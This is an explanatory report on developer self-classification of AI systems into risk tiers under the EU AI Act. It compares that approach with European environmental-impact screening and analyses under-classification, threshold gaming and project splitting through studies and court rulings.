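# Whether developers can be trusted to assign their own AI systems to risk tiers

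## How risk tiers work and why a developer might choose the wrong one

A risk tier is a legal or internal category that determines how strict the duties on a system or project are. Tiers let a regulator impose strict duties on dangerous projects and light ones on harmless projects. Many rules rely on self-classification, in which the developer or user who will bear the duties decides the system's tier, and any official check comes later.

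The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems into tiers by how they are used. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, requires only disclosure from systems such as chatbots, and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. The same document-analysis software may be high-risk in a human resources department and low-risk in marketing, according to *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German start-ups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe. In *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Bird & Bird counted 30 articles on high-risk systems and one on systems that have only transparency duties.

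Environmental law has sorted projects into tiers for decades. Some projects need an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of likely environmental effects that the developer must complete before an authority can approve the project. A rule might require an EIA for every quarry above 25 hectares and send smaller quarries to screening, a step to determine whether they need one too.

Legislators define risk tiers in advance and in the abstract. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's risk levels as "top-down defined". The developer then decides which tier its own system belongs in.

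### Who decides, and when anyone checks

The developer, an outside auditor or the regulator could assign a system's risk tier. The assignment can be checked before the system goes on sale, when the developer files its decision, or much later, after an inspection, a complaint or an accident. The timing of the check matters as much as who assigns the tier, because a developer that needs an official's approval in advance is only applying for a tier, while one whose choice goes unchecked until something goes wrong has, for most practical purposes, set the tier itself.

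The AI Act is closer to the second arrangement. Its main duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make the provider responsible for judging whether its system has a high-risk use, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. The guidelines are not binding, and the duties have not yet taken effect. A research note, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. There is therefore no enforcement record yet to show how well European providers classify their systems under those duties, so the evidence has to come from experiments and from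 older fields.

### Four routes to a wrong tier

The simplest reason a developer might choose the wrong tier is honest error. For *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) turned the AI Act's rules into a web questionnaire and tested it with 78 practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees, 11 under observation and 67 working alone. Participants had trouble with the definition of an AI system and with "safety component", a term that the Act and the EU's machinery regulation define differently. One question required them to judge whether any of 20 other product laws applied and, if so, whether that law required an outside assessment. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported trouble with particular questions, and nine of those named this one. The study reports no error rate, but some of the observed participants answered the question on banned practices by considering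 imaginable misuse instead of the intended use, a mistake that would tend to put a system in too strict a tier.

*Tough Decisions?* (2023), a small experiment by Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, gave 16 people short descriptions of AI systems to classify under the draft Act. On cases that the draft itself mentioned, participants with legal training were right 71% of the time and the others 61%. On hard cases, agreement within each group was poor, at 0.20 among those with legal training and 0.16 among the rest, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are tentative, because the clear cases produced only 32 unaided judgements and participants spent about a minute and a half on each description, less time than a company with a legal department would take. A decision aid raised overall accuracy from 66% to 72%, a difference of two right answers.

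A lawyer alone would not be enough either. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) found that the lawyer on their team missed some high-risk cases that the computer scientists recognised, and vice versa.

The second way a developer can choose the wrong tier is strategic underreporting, which means giving incomplete or favourable information to stay in a lower tier. For example, the appliedAI Institute for Europe treats shift-planning software as possibly low-risk if it relies on predicted customer numbers, but as likely to become high-risk if it relies on characteristics of the employees. A provider whose product uses both could document only the customer numbers. An outsider may be unable to tell this omission from an honest error, because the difference lies in what the provider knew.

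A developer can also seek a lower tier by changing the size or features of a project, or just its description. Suppose the provider removes the employee data from its scheduling software, or the quarry owner digs 24 hectares instead of 26. The lower tier is then correct, and an inspector who checks the label will find no error. Sometimes legislators want this, since a less intrusive product or a smaller quarry does less harm. It becomes a problem when a trivial change removes a large share of the duties. Researchers look for this behaviour by checking for bunching, an unusual number of projects or firms just on the side of a threshold with fewer duties. It is harder to reach a lower tier by changing only the description. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider whose examples or product positioning promote high-risk uses cannot rely on terms of service that exclude them.

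The last route is project splitting, or salami-slicing, which means dividing one project into parts that each fall below a threshold. For example, two neighbouring 20-hectare quarries each fall below a 25-hectare threshold that a single 40-hectare quarry would exceed. Every form may be truthful, and any deception lies in presenting the parts as unrelated. Software is easier to divide than land. The Commission's draft addresses this by treating components that jointly influence a decision as a single system, according to *Guidelines support providers with 'high-risk' AI self-assessments*, a commentary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. An authority would still need to discover that the components belong together.

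### False negatives and false positives

Under-classification means placing a system or project in a lower tier than the rules require, whether by mistake or on purpose. Over-classification means placing it in a higher tier than required. If "positive" means that a system belongs in the higher tier, under-classification is a false negative and over-classification is a false positive. Under-classification leaves the public without protection that the legislator meant it to have. Over-classification burdens the developer with needless work and may keep a harmless product off the market, so developers have a motive of their own to find and correct it, but no such motive to correct under-classification.

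Measuring how reliably developers classify their systems requires two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of systems belonging in the higher tier that developers place below it, and the false positive rate is the share belonging in the lower tier that they place above it. Overall accuracy can be high even when the false negative rate is 100%. For example, if 100 of 1,000 systems are high-risk and developers declare all 1,000 low-risk, they misclassify every high-risk system but are still 90% accurate.

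The appliedAI Institute for Europe studied risk classification by software rather than by developers. Five language models voted on the tier of each start-up's products, and two human reviewers then checked the results. Across the 559 firms that could be classified, the tool was 89.6% accurate. It placed 49 of 270 low-risk firms in the high-risk tier, a false positive rate of about 18%, and put none of the 142 high-risk firms too low. These results suggest a cautious classifier, but the reviewers started from the tool's own labels, which probably raised its measured accuracy. The true tier in such a study is only the one that careful reviewers agreed on, and they could not agree on a tier for another 69 firms from public descriptions.

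### The case for letting developers decide

Supporters of self-assessment argue that the developer already knows what the system does, what data it uses and who is buying it, whereas a regulator would have to learn this for each product. They also argue that most of the regulator's effort would be wasted, because most systems are low-risk. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Examining every spam filter to find the few high-risk systems would delay harmless products and leave scarce officials less time to inspect the risky ones. Much European product-safety law already relies on self-assessment. The manufacturer checks its own product and signs a declaration that it conforms, and only certain kinds of goods require an outside assessor. Wesley Horion of Pinsent Masons describes the AI Act's reliance on providers as a deliberate choice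 to reduce administrative burdens, not a loophole.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe found that 25.4% of the start-ups it could classify belonged in the high-risk tier, well above the Commission's range. But it counted each firm by its riskiest product, which makes the figure higher than a count of systems would, and three quarters of the firms still fell outside that tier. An earlier study of company systems, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), is a bigger problem for the claim about low-risk systems. Under the drafts of the time, appliedAI classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the remaining 40%. Most systems may well be low-risk without being obviously so. The comparison with product safety has a similar weakness, because the EU's rules for classifying medical devices build on decades of practice, while the AI Act has little precedent behind it, as Schnitzer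 and colleagues point out.

Some critics object to self-assessment itself. In AlgorithmWatch's *Statement with 118 organizations*, written while legislators were still negotiating an exemption from high-risk status, the signatories complained that a company subject to the law would decide whether the law applied to it. *The European Union's AI Act*, a scholarly chapter, objects more broadly that the Act hands critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight. Others would keep self-assessment but tighten it. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) asked for verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts and for stronger safeguards around internal checks. Both camps accept that the developer knows the most about its system, but they disagree about what follows from this, because a developer can use that knowledge either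 to classify the system well or to mislead, depending partly on what it stands to gain.

### When under-classification pays

Let C be the extra cost of complying with the higher tier, F the penalty for under-classification, and p the chance that the authority catches it. Suppose also that a developer who is caught must still comply, so that C remains payable. A developer who classifies correctly pays C for certain. One who under-classifies pays nothing with probability 1 − p and pays C + F with probability p, so its expected cost is p(C + F). Under-classifying is therefore the cheaper course when

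p(C + F) < C, that is, when p < C/(C + F).

A study prepared for the Commission in 2021, which the appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes, put first-year compliance costs at €216,000 to €319,000 for one product at a firm of 50 employees. If the compliance cost C is €300,000 and the penalty F is €1 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the break-even chance of detection is 300,000/1,300,000, or about 23%. If the real chance is 10%, under-classifying costs €130,000 on average, which is €170,000 less than complying. At that detection rate, the penalty would have to rise to €2.7 million to remove the advantage.

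The inequality is a version of a result in the economics of law enforcement. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, modelled a profit-maximising firm subject to a pollution standard and a reporting duty, both imperfectly enforceable. Malik (1993) and, independently, Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked how a regulator should design a reporting scheme. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a person who has done harm can report it and pay a sanction r, or keep quiet and, with probability p, be found out and pay a larger sanction s. People report when r is no greater than ps. Substituting C for r and C + F for s gives the condition for honest classification.

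Kaplow and Shavell's main finding is that an enforcement scheme with self-reporting can produce the same behaviour as any scheme without it, at lower cost, because inspectors need not examine people who have already come forward. The saving can vanish if handling the reports is expensive. It also depends on a credible threat against those who stay silent, so the theory does not support self-classification that nobody checks. The analogy with risk tiers is imperfect in one important way. Their regulator can encourage honesty by lowering r, the charge for owning up. In a tier system, most of C is the cost of the safeguards themselves, so a regulator who cuts it may be cutting the protection that the tier exists to provide.

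Kaplow and Shavell add inspectors' mistakes to the model. If inspectors miss 30% of the under-classified systems they examine, the break-even chance of examination in the example rises from 23% to 33%.

The formula omits several things that encourage honest classification. Bad publicity adds to the developer's loss on detection. If exposure would also cost the developer €500,000 in lost business, the break-even chance falls to about 17%. The developer can also be liable to injured people even if no regulator ever investigates. Professional norms may matter more than either, since many engineers and compliance officers would not sign a false classification for any amount of money, and a calculation of expected costs does not describe their behaviour.

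Other omitted factors make the lower tier more attractive. A penalty cannot take more than the developer has. If a start-up can lose at most €500,000, its break-even chance of detection is 60%, however large the fine on paper. Uncertainty about the rule also raises the break-even chance. A developer who thinks its system is only 50% likely to belong in the higher tier will halve its estimate of the expected loss, which raises the break-even chance to 46%. The appliedAI Institute for Europe advises authorities to credit good-faith efforts and to keep fines as a last resort. That is fair to developers who misunderstand the rule, but it also lowers F for any who can plausibly claim they did.

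A developer's decision depends on how likely it thinks detection is. Kaplow and Shavell note that some people underestimate the odds or the size of the sanction, and that others do not know they have done anything reportable, like a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin. No penalty will make that firm report until it learns that the chemical is regulated. Others know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. If job applicants never learn that a provider's software ranks them, the provider can expect few complaints and may face a much lower chance of detection than the average an outsider would estimate.

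## Environmental screening in Europe: which projects escape full assessment

Before work begins on a quarry or a shopping centre in the European Union, the developer must usually satisfy an official that the project does not need a full environmental assessment. AI providers cannot expect a similar check under the AI Act. Environmental screening dates from 1985, so researchers have had time to compare the projects that officials exempted from full assessment with those they did not.

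### From project list to decision

The EU's EIA Directive contains two lists of projects. Projects in Annex I, such as motorways and large power stations, always need a full assessment. Those in Annex II, including wind farms, shopping centres and car parks, may or may not need one. According to Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria in Respect of Projects* (2025), a law firm's review for the Irish planning regulator, each member state may examine Annex II projects case by case, set thresholds for them, or combine the two. Whichever it chooses, it must take account of the criteria in Annex III, which include the project's characteristics, location and potential impact.

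A project automatically needs a full assessment if its size reaches an inclusion threshold, and needs neither an assessment nor screening if it falls below an exclusion threshold. Countries that use both thresholds screen the projects in between, which is known as a traffic light system. Some add a safety net that lets the authority review a small project anyway if, for example, its site is ecologically sensitive.

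When a project needs screening, the developer first gives the authority the information Annex IIA requires about the project, its site and its likely significant effects. The authority then decides whether significant effects are likely. If it decides they are, the developer must produce a full report, and the public can comment before the authority rules on the project. If not, the project needs only its ordinary permits.

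Ireland, for example, requires a full assessment for projects of more than 500 homes. For a proposal of 300, the planning authority first carries out a preliminary examination of the scheme's nature, size and location. If it sees no real likelihood of significant effects, the screening ends. If it has realistic doubts, it asks for the developer's screening information and makes a formal determination. If it already sees a real likelihood of significant effects, it requires the full report at once.

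Whether a housing scheme needs screening depends partly on the country. *Environment Impact Assessment Traffic Lights Study* (McCormack, 2022), a consultant's report to the Irish government, compares the rules for housing and urban development. England exempts schemes of up to 150 homes from screening if they cover no more than five hectares. Scotland exempts schemes only up to half a hectare, and Slovenia only up to two. Slovenia also requires a full assessment for any residential scheme above ten hectares. At 30 homes per hectare, a density McCormack uses for illustration, a 100-home scheme would cover a little over three hectares, so it would normally escape screening in England but need it in Scotland and Slovenia.

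No EU-wide error rate exists for screening decisions. The European Commission's *On the Application and Effectiveness of the EIA Directive*, an early review, found very large differences between national thresholds but did not investigate the reasons for them. Many member states did not keep accurate annual counts of their assessments. The evidence on what screening misses comes from studies of single regions.

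### Supplying the facts and deciding the tier

Under the AI Act, the provider describes its system and decides which tier it belongs in, whereas in environmental screening the developer only describes the project and officials choose the tier. The evidence from environmental law is therefore only partly relevant to pure self-classification. It shows how well officials choose a tier when much of their information comes from an interested party.

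The division of labour protects better against a developer's bad judgement than against missing information. An official can overrule a developer who accurately describes a 30-hectare quarry but calls its effects trivial. If the developer leaves a colony of rare bats out of the description, the official may never learn of it unless a neighbour objects or a public database records the colony. A wrong tier can result from bad information or from bad judgement about good information, and a researcher who sees only the outcome cannot tell which.

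The information developers supply for screening may be poor. The European Commission reported that about half of the member states had some research on the quality of developers' environmental statements, the reports at the centre of a full assessment. These studies found that up to 50% of statements did not fully meet the Directive's requirements. The finding is old, and a statement can fall short because a section is missing or because one is misleading. But screening documents are shorter and get less scrutiny than full statements, so they are probably not much better.

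The facts that reach an official also tend to come with a judgement attached. *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (2018) examined ten recent assessments from British Columbia, Canada. The practitioners who carried them out applied a numerical threshold to fewer than 10% of the environmental and social components they evaluated. Whenever a predicted impact exceeded a threshold, they found a reason to call it insignificant. Some argued that the impact would be brief or local, or that the area had already passed the limit without the project. Others pointed to uncertainty in the model or substituted a less strict threshold. Any one of these arguments might be sound, but it is hard to believe that all of them were. Ten full assessments provide no direct evidence of screening error, but they show that a numerical limit does little to constrain the person applying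 it if that person may explain away the excess.

### What officials let through in Trentino

The best measurement of the impact that screening misses comes from Trentino, a mountainous region of northern Italy. *Land take and the effectiveness of project screening in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Geneletti, Biasiolli and Morrison-Saunders, 2017) measures how much farmland or natural land each project converted to artificial use, which includes ski runs. The researchers laid the outlines of 217 projects over a land-cover map from 2000 and calculated the overlap. Earlier researchers had mostly interviewed experts or reviewed officials' decisions.

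Trentino uses thresholds to send the largest projects straight to full assessment and to exempt the smallest. Projects in between receive a preliminary assessment, after which the authority has 45 days to decide whether to require a full one. The authority works from a short report based mainly on existing data, and the public has no formal right to take part.

The 217 projects entered this system between 2001 and 2015, and all were quarries, roads, ski areas or small urban developments. Eighty-nine went straight to full assessment. Officials examined the other 128 case by case and sent 18 of them (14%) to full assessment, while the remaining 110 received only the preliminary assessment. The averages below are calculated from the areas that Geneletti and colleagues report.

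| Project type | Examined case by case | Sent on to full assessment | Average land take if sent on | Average land take if let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski areas | 37 | 7 | 32.3 ha | 5.2 ha |
| Small urban developments | 37 | 6 | 10.4 ha | 2.6 ha |
| Quarries | 40 | 4 | 2.5 ha | 8.9 ha |
| Roads | 14 | 1 | 2.6 ha | 7.5 ha |

For ski areas and urban developments the examination did what it was meant to do, since officials picked out the projects that took far more land. (The ski figures contain a slip, because the land take given for the seven projects sent on exceeds their total footprint. But even by footprint those seven were nearly four times as large, on average, as the ones let through.)

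The result was the reverse for quarries. The 36 that officials exempted from full assessment took about 3.5 times as much undeveloped land, on average, as the four they sent to it. The four also had smaller total footprints, at 5.4 hectares against 15.1, so they were not large quarries on already developed ground. The region's fixed thresholds sorted quarries better than its officials did, since the 38 that went straight to full assessment took an average of 12.1 hectares.

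Four quarries is a small sample, and officials may have had good reasons for choosing them. Geneletti and colleagues acknowledge that concerns about health or water, rather than land, may have prompted the decision. A small quarry above a town's drinking water could need a full assessment more than a large one on a remote hillside. Such concerns would explain why officials required full assessments for the four, but not whether they were right to exempt the other 36. The road result comes from a single project, so it supports no conclusion.

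Projects with only a preliminary assessment caused 31% of all the land take in the study by Geneletti and colleagues, based on the areas in their table (656 of 2,086 hectares). They report the share as 40.8%, the study's best-known figure, but a share of about 41% fits only if ski areas are left out. Even 31% is large for projects that officials had judged not to need a closer look, and it excludes every project small enough to be exempt from the start.

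These findings do not give a false negative rate, because the study does not try to establish which of the 110 projects should have had a full assessment. They also do not show developers' intent. The study measures land, not what developers wrote, so it cannot distinguish a quarry owner who played down the damage from one who described it accurately to an official who thought it acceptable.

Part of the missed impact may involve no error. The 31 small urban developments that officials let through took only 2.6 hectares each, and an official could reasonably call any one of them insignificant. Together they took 81 hectares, more than the six that officials sent for full assessment. Assigning tiers one project at a time will miss this kind of harm even if every assignment is correct.

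Geneletti and colleagues propose a modest remedy, which is to require every preliminary report to state how much land the project would take. This can be measured from existing maps with little effort. The requirement would help if officials passed the large quarries because nobody had given them the figure. It would help less if they knew the figure and discounted it.

### Discretion in South Australia and fixed lists in Brazil

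If Trentino's officials made mistakes, they made them while using discretion. South Australia's screening also relies on discretion, and researchers there examined whether it was adequate. They studied large projects in the state's directories of major developments that had escaped formal assessment, leaving out the twelve entries that had triggered it, such as a desalination plant and the expansion of the Olympic Dam mine. They concluded that decisions needed to be much more consistent and transparent if screening was to protect the environment properly. This is a judgement about how officials decide, not an error rate, but it agrees with the evidence from the Trentino quarries.

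In south-eastern Brazil, state agencies screen mostly by fixed lists that assign a project to a class according to its type, size and potential to pollute. Another group of researchers took four real projects that the state of Minas Gerais had licensed: a hydroelectric plant, a granite mine, a sewage works and a petrol station. They invented near-identical projects in three neighbouring states and filled in the licence applications for each, twelve in all. They then confirmed the likely decisions through interviews, including 13 with representatives of the state agencies.

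Only the hydroelectric plant would have faced much the same requirements everywhere. Minas Gerais put the granite mine in its lowest impact class, charged less than $400 and authorised it one day after the application, with no impact study or public hearing. Rio de Janeiro would probably have put the same mine in a middle class, which would have meant a fee of $28,841, a comprehensive study, at least one hearing and a wait of many months or even years. Minas Gerais also authorised the petrol station in a day, based on the developer's own declaration that it met environmental standards. Two of the other states would probably have asked for a simplified study.

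Brazilian states measured the size of a mine differently. Minas Gerais used cubic metres of rock produced per year, Espírito Santo used hectares of proven reserves, and São Paulo used both the area mined and the total volume extracted. The researchers suspected that politics explained the differences more than geography did, and noted that the state with the most lenient treatment of granite also has Brazil's largest mining reserves.

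These were simulations of likely decisions, and the researchers chose the four projects arbitrarily, so the results do not show how often states disagree. They do show that a study of misclassification can miss projects that the rules themselves put in too low a class. An owner who truthfully put the granite mine in the lowest class in Minas Gerais would have followed that state's rules, yet the mine would do the same damage in Rio de Janeiro. Clear criteria make it easier to tell whether a developer has followed the rule, but they do not ensure that the rule puts dangerous projects in the higher tier. The lists did this poorly because they mostly ignored how vulnerable the site was.

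### Needless screening in Ireland

Ireland has been more concerned about the opposite problem, unnecessary screening. It has inclusion thresholds but no exclusion thresholds, so planners must give at least a preliminary examination to every project of a listed type, however small. McCormack found one planner's report that considered whether a house extension needed an environmental impact assessment and concluded that it did not. The extension ended up in the correct tier, so the problem was wasted checking rather than over-classification.

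To find out how much of the checking was needless, McCormack used software to search thousands of planning files and record the number of homes and whether each file contained an environmental impact assessment (EIA) report. Of 3,065 housing cases from six local authorities, only 27 had both fewer than 250 homes and an EIA report. Among 1,292 larger schemes that went to the national planning board, fewer than 10% had reports in almost every size band up to 274 homes. McCormack also read three random samples of 100 applications, one each from business districts, other built-up areas and the countryside, and found no EIA reports.

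Some small schemes had reports because the developer volunteered one. McCormack suggests that these developers were being cautious, or thought it quicker to prepare a report at the start than to wait for the board to demand one. So developers sometimes put themselves in the higher tier when they are unsure, at least if a later correction would delay them. Other small schemes had reports because they would pass 500 homes when added to an approved project on the same site.

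Based on this evidence, McCormack proposed exempting schemes of fewer than 250 homes from screening, along with other urban development on sites under one hectare in business districts and under five hectares elsewhere. Planners could still call in a small project that worried them.

The case for some exemption is strong, since screening a kitchen extension benefits nobody. The evidence for the particular thresholds is weaker, because McCormack counted reports, not environmental damage. A scheme without a report may have been harmless, or the authority may have let it proceed with little scrutiny, as Trentino's officials did with the large quarries. Using past decisions to set the threshold assumes that those decisions were right.

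The samples also provide limited reassurance. Although none of the 100 rural applications sampled had a report, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, or some 2,500 of the 83,167 rural applications in the data. Eighty of the 100 were for new homes or changes to existing ones, so the sample provides little evidence about a four-hectare industrial site that would also escape screening. Site area can also make a small project look large. In the sample from other built-up areas, the only application above the existing ten-hectare inclusion threshold was for converting eight attics on a housing estate covering 14.6 hectares.

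Fieldfisher Ireland took a more cautious view three years later. Examining every project individually would probably be unnecessary in many cases, but a rigid threshold could let a small but damaging project, especially one near a protected site, get permission without any environmental screening. The review did not recommend a single system, but it judged a safety net prudent wherever a country exempts projects by size.

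Ireland's Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage then asked the public whether to exempt smaller housing, urban and wastewater projects, in *Public Consultation Environmental Impact Assessments Screening Thresholds* (2026), which closed on 30 June. The aim is to free most small housing and urban schemes from formal screening, according to *environment and planning*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. For the Chartered Institute of Building, Kilroy (2026), in *Public Consultation on Environmental Impact Assessments (EIA) Screening Thresholds*, supported a traffic-light system but blamed planning delays largely on understaffed local authorities. If Kilroy is right, exemptions will save less time than the government hopes, though they would let the few available planners concentrate on larger projects.

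An exclusion threshold moves environmental law closer to self-classification. No official screens projects below the threshold, so the developer's own count of homes or hectares determines whether a project is exempt, unless somebody challenges it. The risk of a wrong count is small for housing, because a planner can check the number against the drawings. The risk grows when the quantity being measured is harder to observe. Any fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to size their projects just below it.

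The EU is also considering lighter rules for changes to existing projects. Under a Commission proposal from December 2025, summarised in the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*, authorities would still screen changes and extensions, but could require a full assessment only for major works with environmental risks at least similar to those of the original project. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 30 September 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026). Parliament has since adopted its own by 367 votes to 268, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*, and the two institutions have yet to negotiate a final text.

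Environmental groups object that an old factory could avoid assessment indefinitely if its owner never undertook major works. *Letter to ambassadors on the Regulation on speeding up environmental assessments* (2026), from the EEB, a European federation of such groups, points out that some installations have never been assessed. For those installations, the proposed test would compare each change with an original project whose effects nobody had formally assessed.

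## Splitting projects to avoid assessment

Officials screening a project start from the developer's application, and the developer decides how much it covers. A developer who wants to avoid a full EIA can therefore split the project into smaller applications and describe each part truthfully.

### Four ways to divide a forest

The European Court of Justice case *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999) concerned Irish forestry rules. Regulations from 1996 required an environmental impact assessment for any new forest covering more than 70 hectares. To prevent splitting, officials also had to count towards that total any adjacent land that the applicant had planted, directly or through others, in the previous three years.

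Suppose an investor wants to plant 180 hectares in three blocks of 60. A single application would be far above the threshold. If the investor applies for adjoining blocks in successive years, the second brings the total to 120 hectares and triggers an assessment. The investor can avoid this by choosing blocks that do not adjoin, because officials count each one separately as 60 hectares. The investor can also avoid it by waiting just over three years between blocks, which completes the planting a little over six years after it began.

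The investor can also divide the forest between owners. Three companies could each plant a block in the same year, and officials would add the blocks together only if they discovered that the companies were acting for one person. The investor can divide the work between permits too, for example by applying separately for the access road. This does not reduce the planted area, but it keeps the road's effects out of any decision about the trees.

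Three neighbouring farmers who each planted 60 hectares without consulting one another would do the same damage as the investor's three companies, but they would not have split a project. The law lets authorities treat the investor's blocks as a single project. To address the farmers' combined damage, authorities need cumulative assessment, which adds up the effects of separate projects in the same area.

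### What the Spanish study found

*Project splitting in environmental impact assessment* (Enríquez de Salamanca, 2016) is the best-known study of the practice. It draws on academic literature, legislation, court rulings and professional practice, mainly in Spain, and concludes that splitting is much more common than people generally accept.

The study does not estimate how often developers split projects, and these sources could not provide a reliable rate. Court rulings cover only the splits that somebody noticed and could afford to challenge, and a practitioner's experience is not a random sample. A successful split leaves only several small, accurate applications in the files. The conclusion is one expert's judgement and may well be right, but nobody can say whether developers split one project in five or one in a hundred.

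Enríquez de Salamanca also argues that legislators have concentrated on developers who split a project to escape assessment, although developers split projects in several ways and for several reasons. Court cases support this. In one, a British council applied early for part of a scheme because a government grant was about to expire. In another, a wind farm company left out its power line because it expected to seek permission for it later. The company did carry out an EIA, so its project was already in the higher tier and the split only reduced what the assessment covered.

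The study proposes six remedies. Regulations should explicitly prohibit splitting, and officials should examine projects case by case instead of applying size thresholds, because a developer can divide a project into parts that each fall below a threshold. The authority that approves the project should be more involved in the assessment. Scoping, which settles what an assessment must cover, should be compulsory, and developers should not be able to exclude parts of a project once the assessment has begun. Finally, governments should strengthen strategic environmental assessment, which examines a whole plan or programme before anyone applies for permission to build the individual projects in it.

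Replacing thresholds with case-by-case examination has drawbacks that the other remedies do not. It required Irish planners to consider house extensions, and officials in Trentino used their discretion to let large quarries through. It also fails if the official examining one part of a project does not know about the others.

### Three rulings from the EU's court

In the Irish case, the European Commission objected to thresholds of 70 hectares for forestry, 100 for land reclamation and 50 for peat extraction. One of its examples was the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, where a survey had found 59 newly reclaimed sites. They covered 256 hectares in total, an average of just over four each, and none came near the 100-hectare threshold. Landowners had bulldozed limestone pavement and destroyed archaeological remains without any EIA. The Commission also described Clonfinane Bog,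 where peat extraction began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares. The extraction had grown past the threshold by 1996, when someone first asked whether it needed an assessment.

Ireland replied that the Commission had shown only a theoretical possibility of abuse. The court held that no proof of abuse was necessary, because the defect lay in the wording of the Irish rules. A country that sets a threshold by size alone exceeds its discretion if it does not also prevent developers from defeating the law's purpose by splitting projects, unless all the exempt projects, taken together, are unlikely to have significant effects. Because the court did not require proof of abuse, the ruling is weak evidence that Irish developers were splitting projects on purpose. The 59 sites in the Burren may have belonged to dozens of farmers acting independently.

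Ireland later lowered its forestry and peat thresholds to comply, according to a summary of the new regulations by the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency. But Green News' *Commission tackles Ireland on peat extraction problems* (2019) reported that the Commission was again taking action against Ireland over peat extraction, twenty years after the ruling.

The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Spain* (2004) concerned a second track that Spain was adding to a 13.2-kilometre section of railway between Las Palmas and Oropesa, including 7.64 kilometres on a new route around the town of Benicasim. The EIA Directive requires an assessment for long-distance railway lines. Spain argued that a line between two towns 13.2 kilometres apart was not long-distance. The court replied that the section belonged to a 251-kilometre line from Valencia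 to Tarragona. If it accepted Spain's argument, a government could exempt any railway from assessment by building it in short sections. Spain also argued that it had acted in good faith, which the court called irrelevant.

In the European Court of Justice case *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the developer was Madrid's city council, which was rebuilding almost all of the M-30 ring road and had divided the work into 15 projects. Regional rules required an EIA for work on more than five kilometres of road, and only one of the projects exceeded that length. By some estimates, the full scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25%. The council said it had never intended to avoid the Directive, which it believed did not cover urban roads.

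The court held that the Directive did cover them, and that a developer could not escape it by splitting a project. If several projects are likely to have significant effects together, they must not all avoid assessment because officials considered each one alone. The court left the Spanish judge to decide whether the 15 projects belonged together, and suggested considering how close together and how similar they were, and how they interacted.

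The Spanish judge then ruled against several of the tunnel sections because they lacked an assessment, according to the MEP Carnero González's parliamentary question *Schriftelijke vraag E-6095/08* (2008). The victory came too late for the residents of Madrid. The campaign group Transport & Environment notes in *EIA for urban roads* that work on the southern stretch had finished more than a year before the court's adviser gave an opinion. The whole road was almost complete by the time of the ruling, according to the group's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*.

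### Deciding what belongs together

British courts, which apply regulations derived from the Directive, have had to decide when several parts form one project. In *R (Ashchurch RPC) v Tewkesbury BC* (2023), the Court of Appeal considered a road bridge that Tewkesbury Borough Council planned to build over a railway in the middle of a field. The council would then remove the construction roads and fence the bridge off. The bridge's only purpose was to open up land for housing. The council had secured just over £8.1 million from the government for it, and had promised in return to use its best endeavours to deliver 826 homes. But it screened the bridge alone and decided that no EIA was necessary.

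Because the council was both the developer and the authority responsible for screening, the case comes close to self-classification. The council argued that it could not assess the housing because nobody had yet applied to build it. Lady Justice Andrews answered that this confused what the project is with what effects it will have. An authority can know that a bridge is meant to serve 826 homes even if it struggles to predict the effects of those homes. If the council's argument were accepted, a developer could conceal its larger plans and submit them piece by piece. The court quashed the permission because the council had never asked whether the bridge was an integral part of a larger project. It left that question to the council but observed that the evidence strongly suggested the bridge was part of one.

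A 2019 High Court case, *Wingfield*, provides a list of factors to consider. Canterbury's council had approved a scheme of up to 370 homes next to a site where it had already permitted development, and an objector argued that the two were one project. According to the barrister Lawrence, in *When two become one*, the court considered four things:

- whether the same person owned or promoted both sites
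- whether the same committee decided both applications on the same day, using reports that referred to each other
- whether one part could function without the other
- whether each part was justified on its own merits and would go ahead independently

The court concluded that the Canterbury sites were separate projects. In a 2013 case, by contrast, judges treated a biomass plant and a heat and power plant as one project because an underground gas pipe linked them and each depended on the other. (The same question arises when a provider divides an AI system into components or a training run into stages.)

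Shared infrastructure is harder to classify, because it may serve one development or many. The construction company Larkfleet argued that a relief road at Grantham and the housing it would help open up were a single project. IEMA's *Case law when two developments constitute a single project* reports that the court found the two connected but sufficiently independent. The town needed the road as part of a bypass whether or not anyone built the houses. The law firm Brodies describes a similar result at Llandaff, where a sewage pumping station was not part of a large housing development because it would also serve other sites. Even when one development clearly depends on another, the two may not count as a single project. The Sizewell C nuclear power station will need a permanent supply of drinking water, but the court did not require its assessment to cover that supply.

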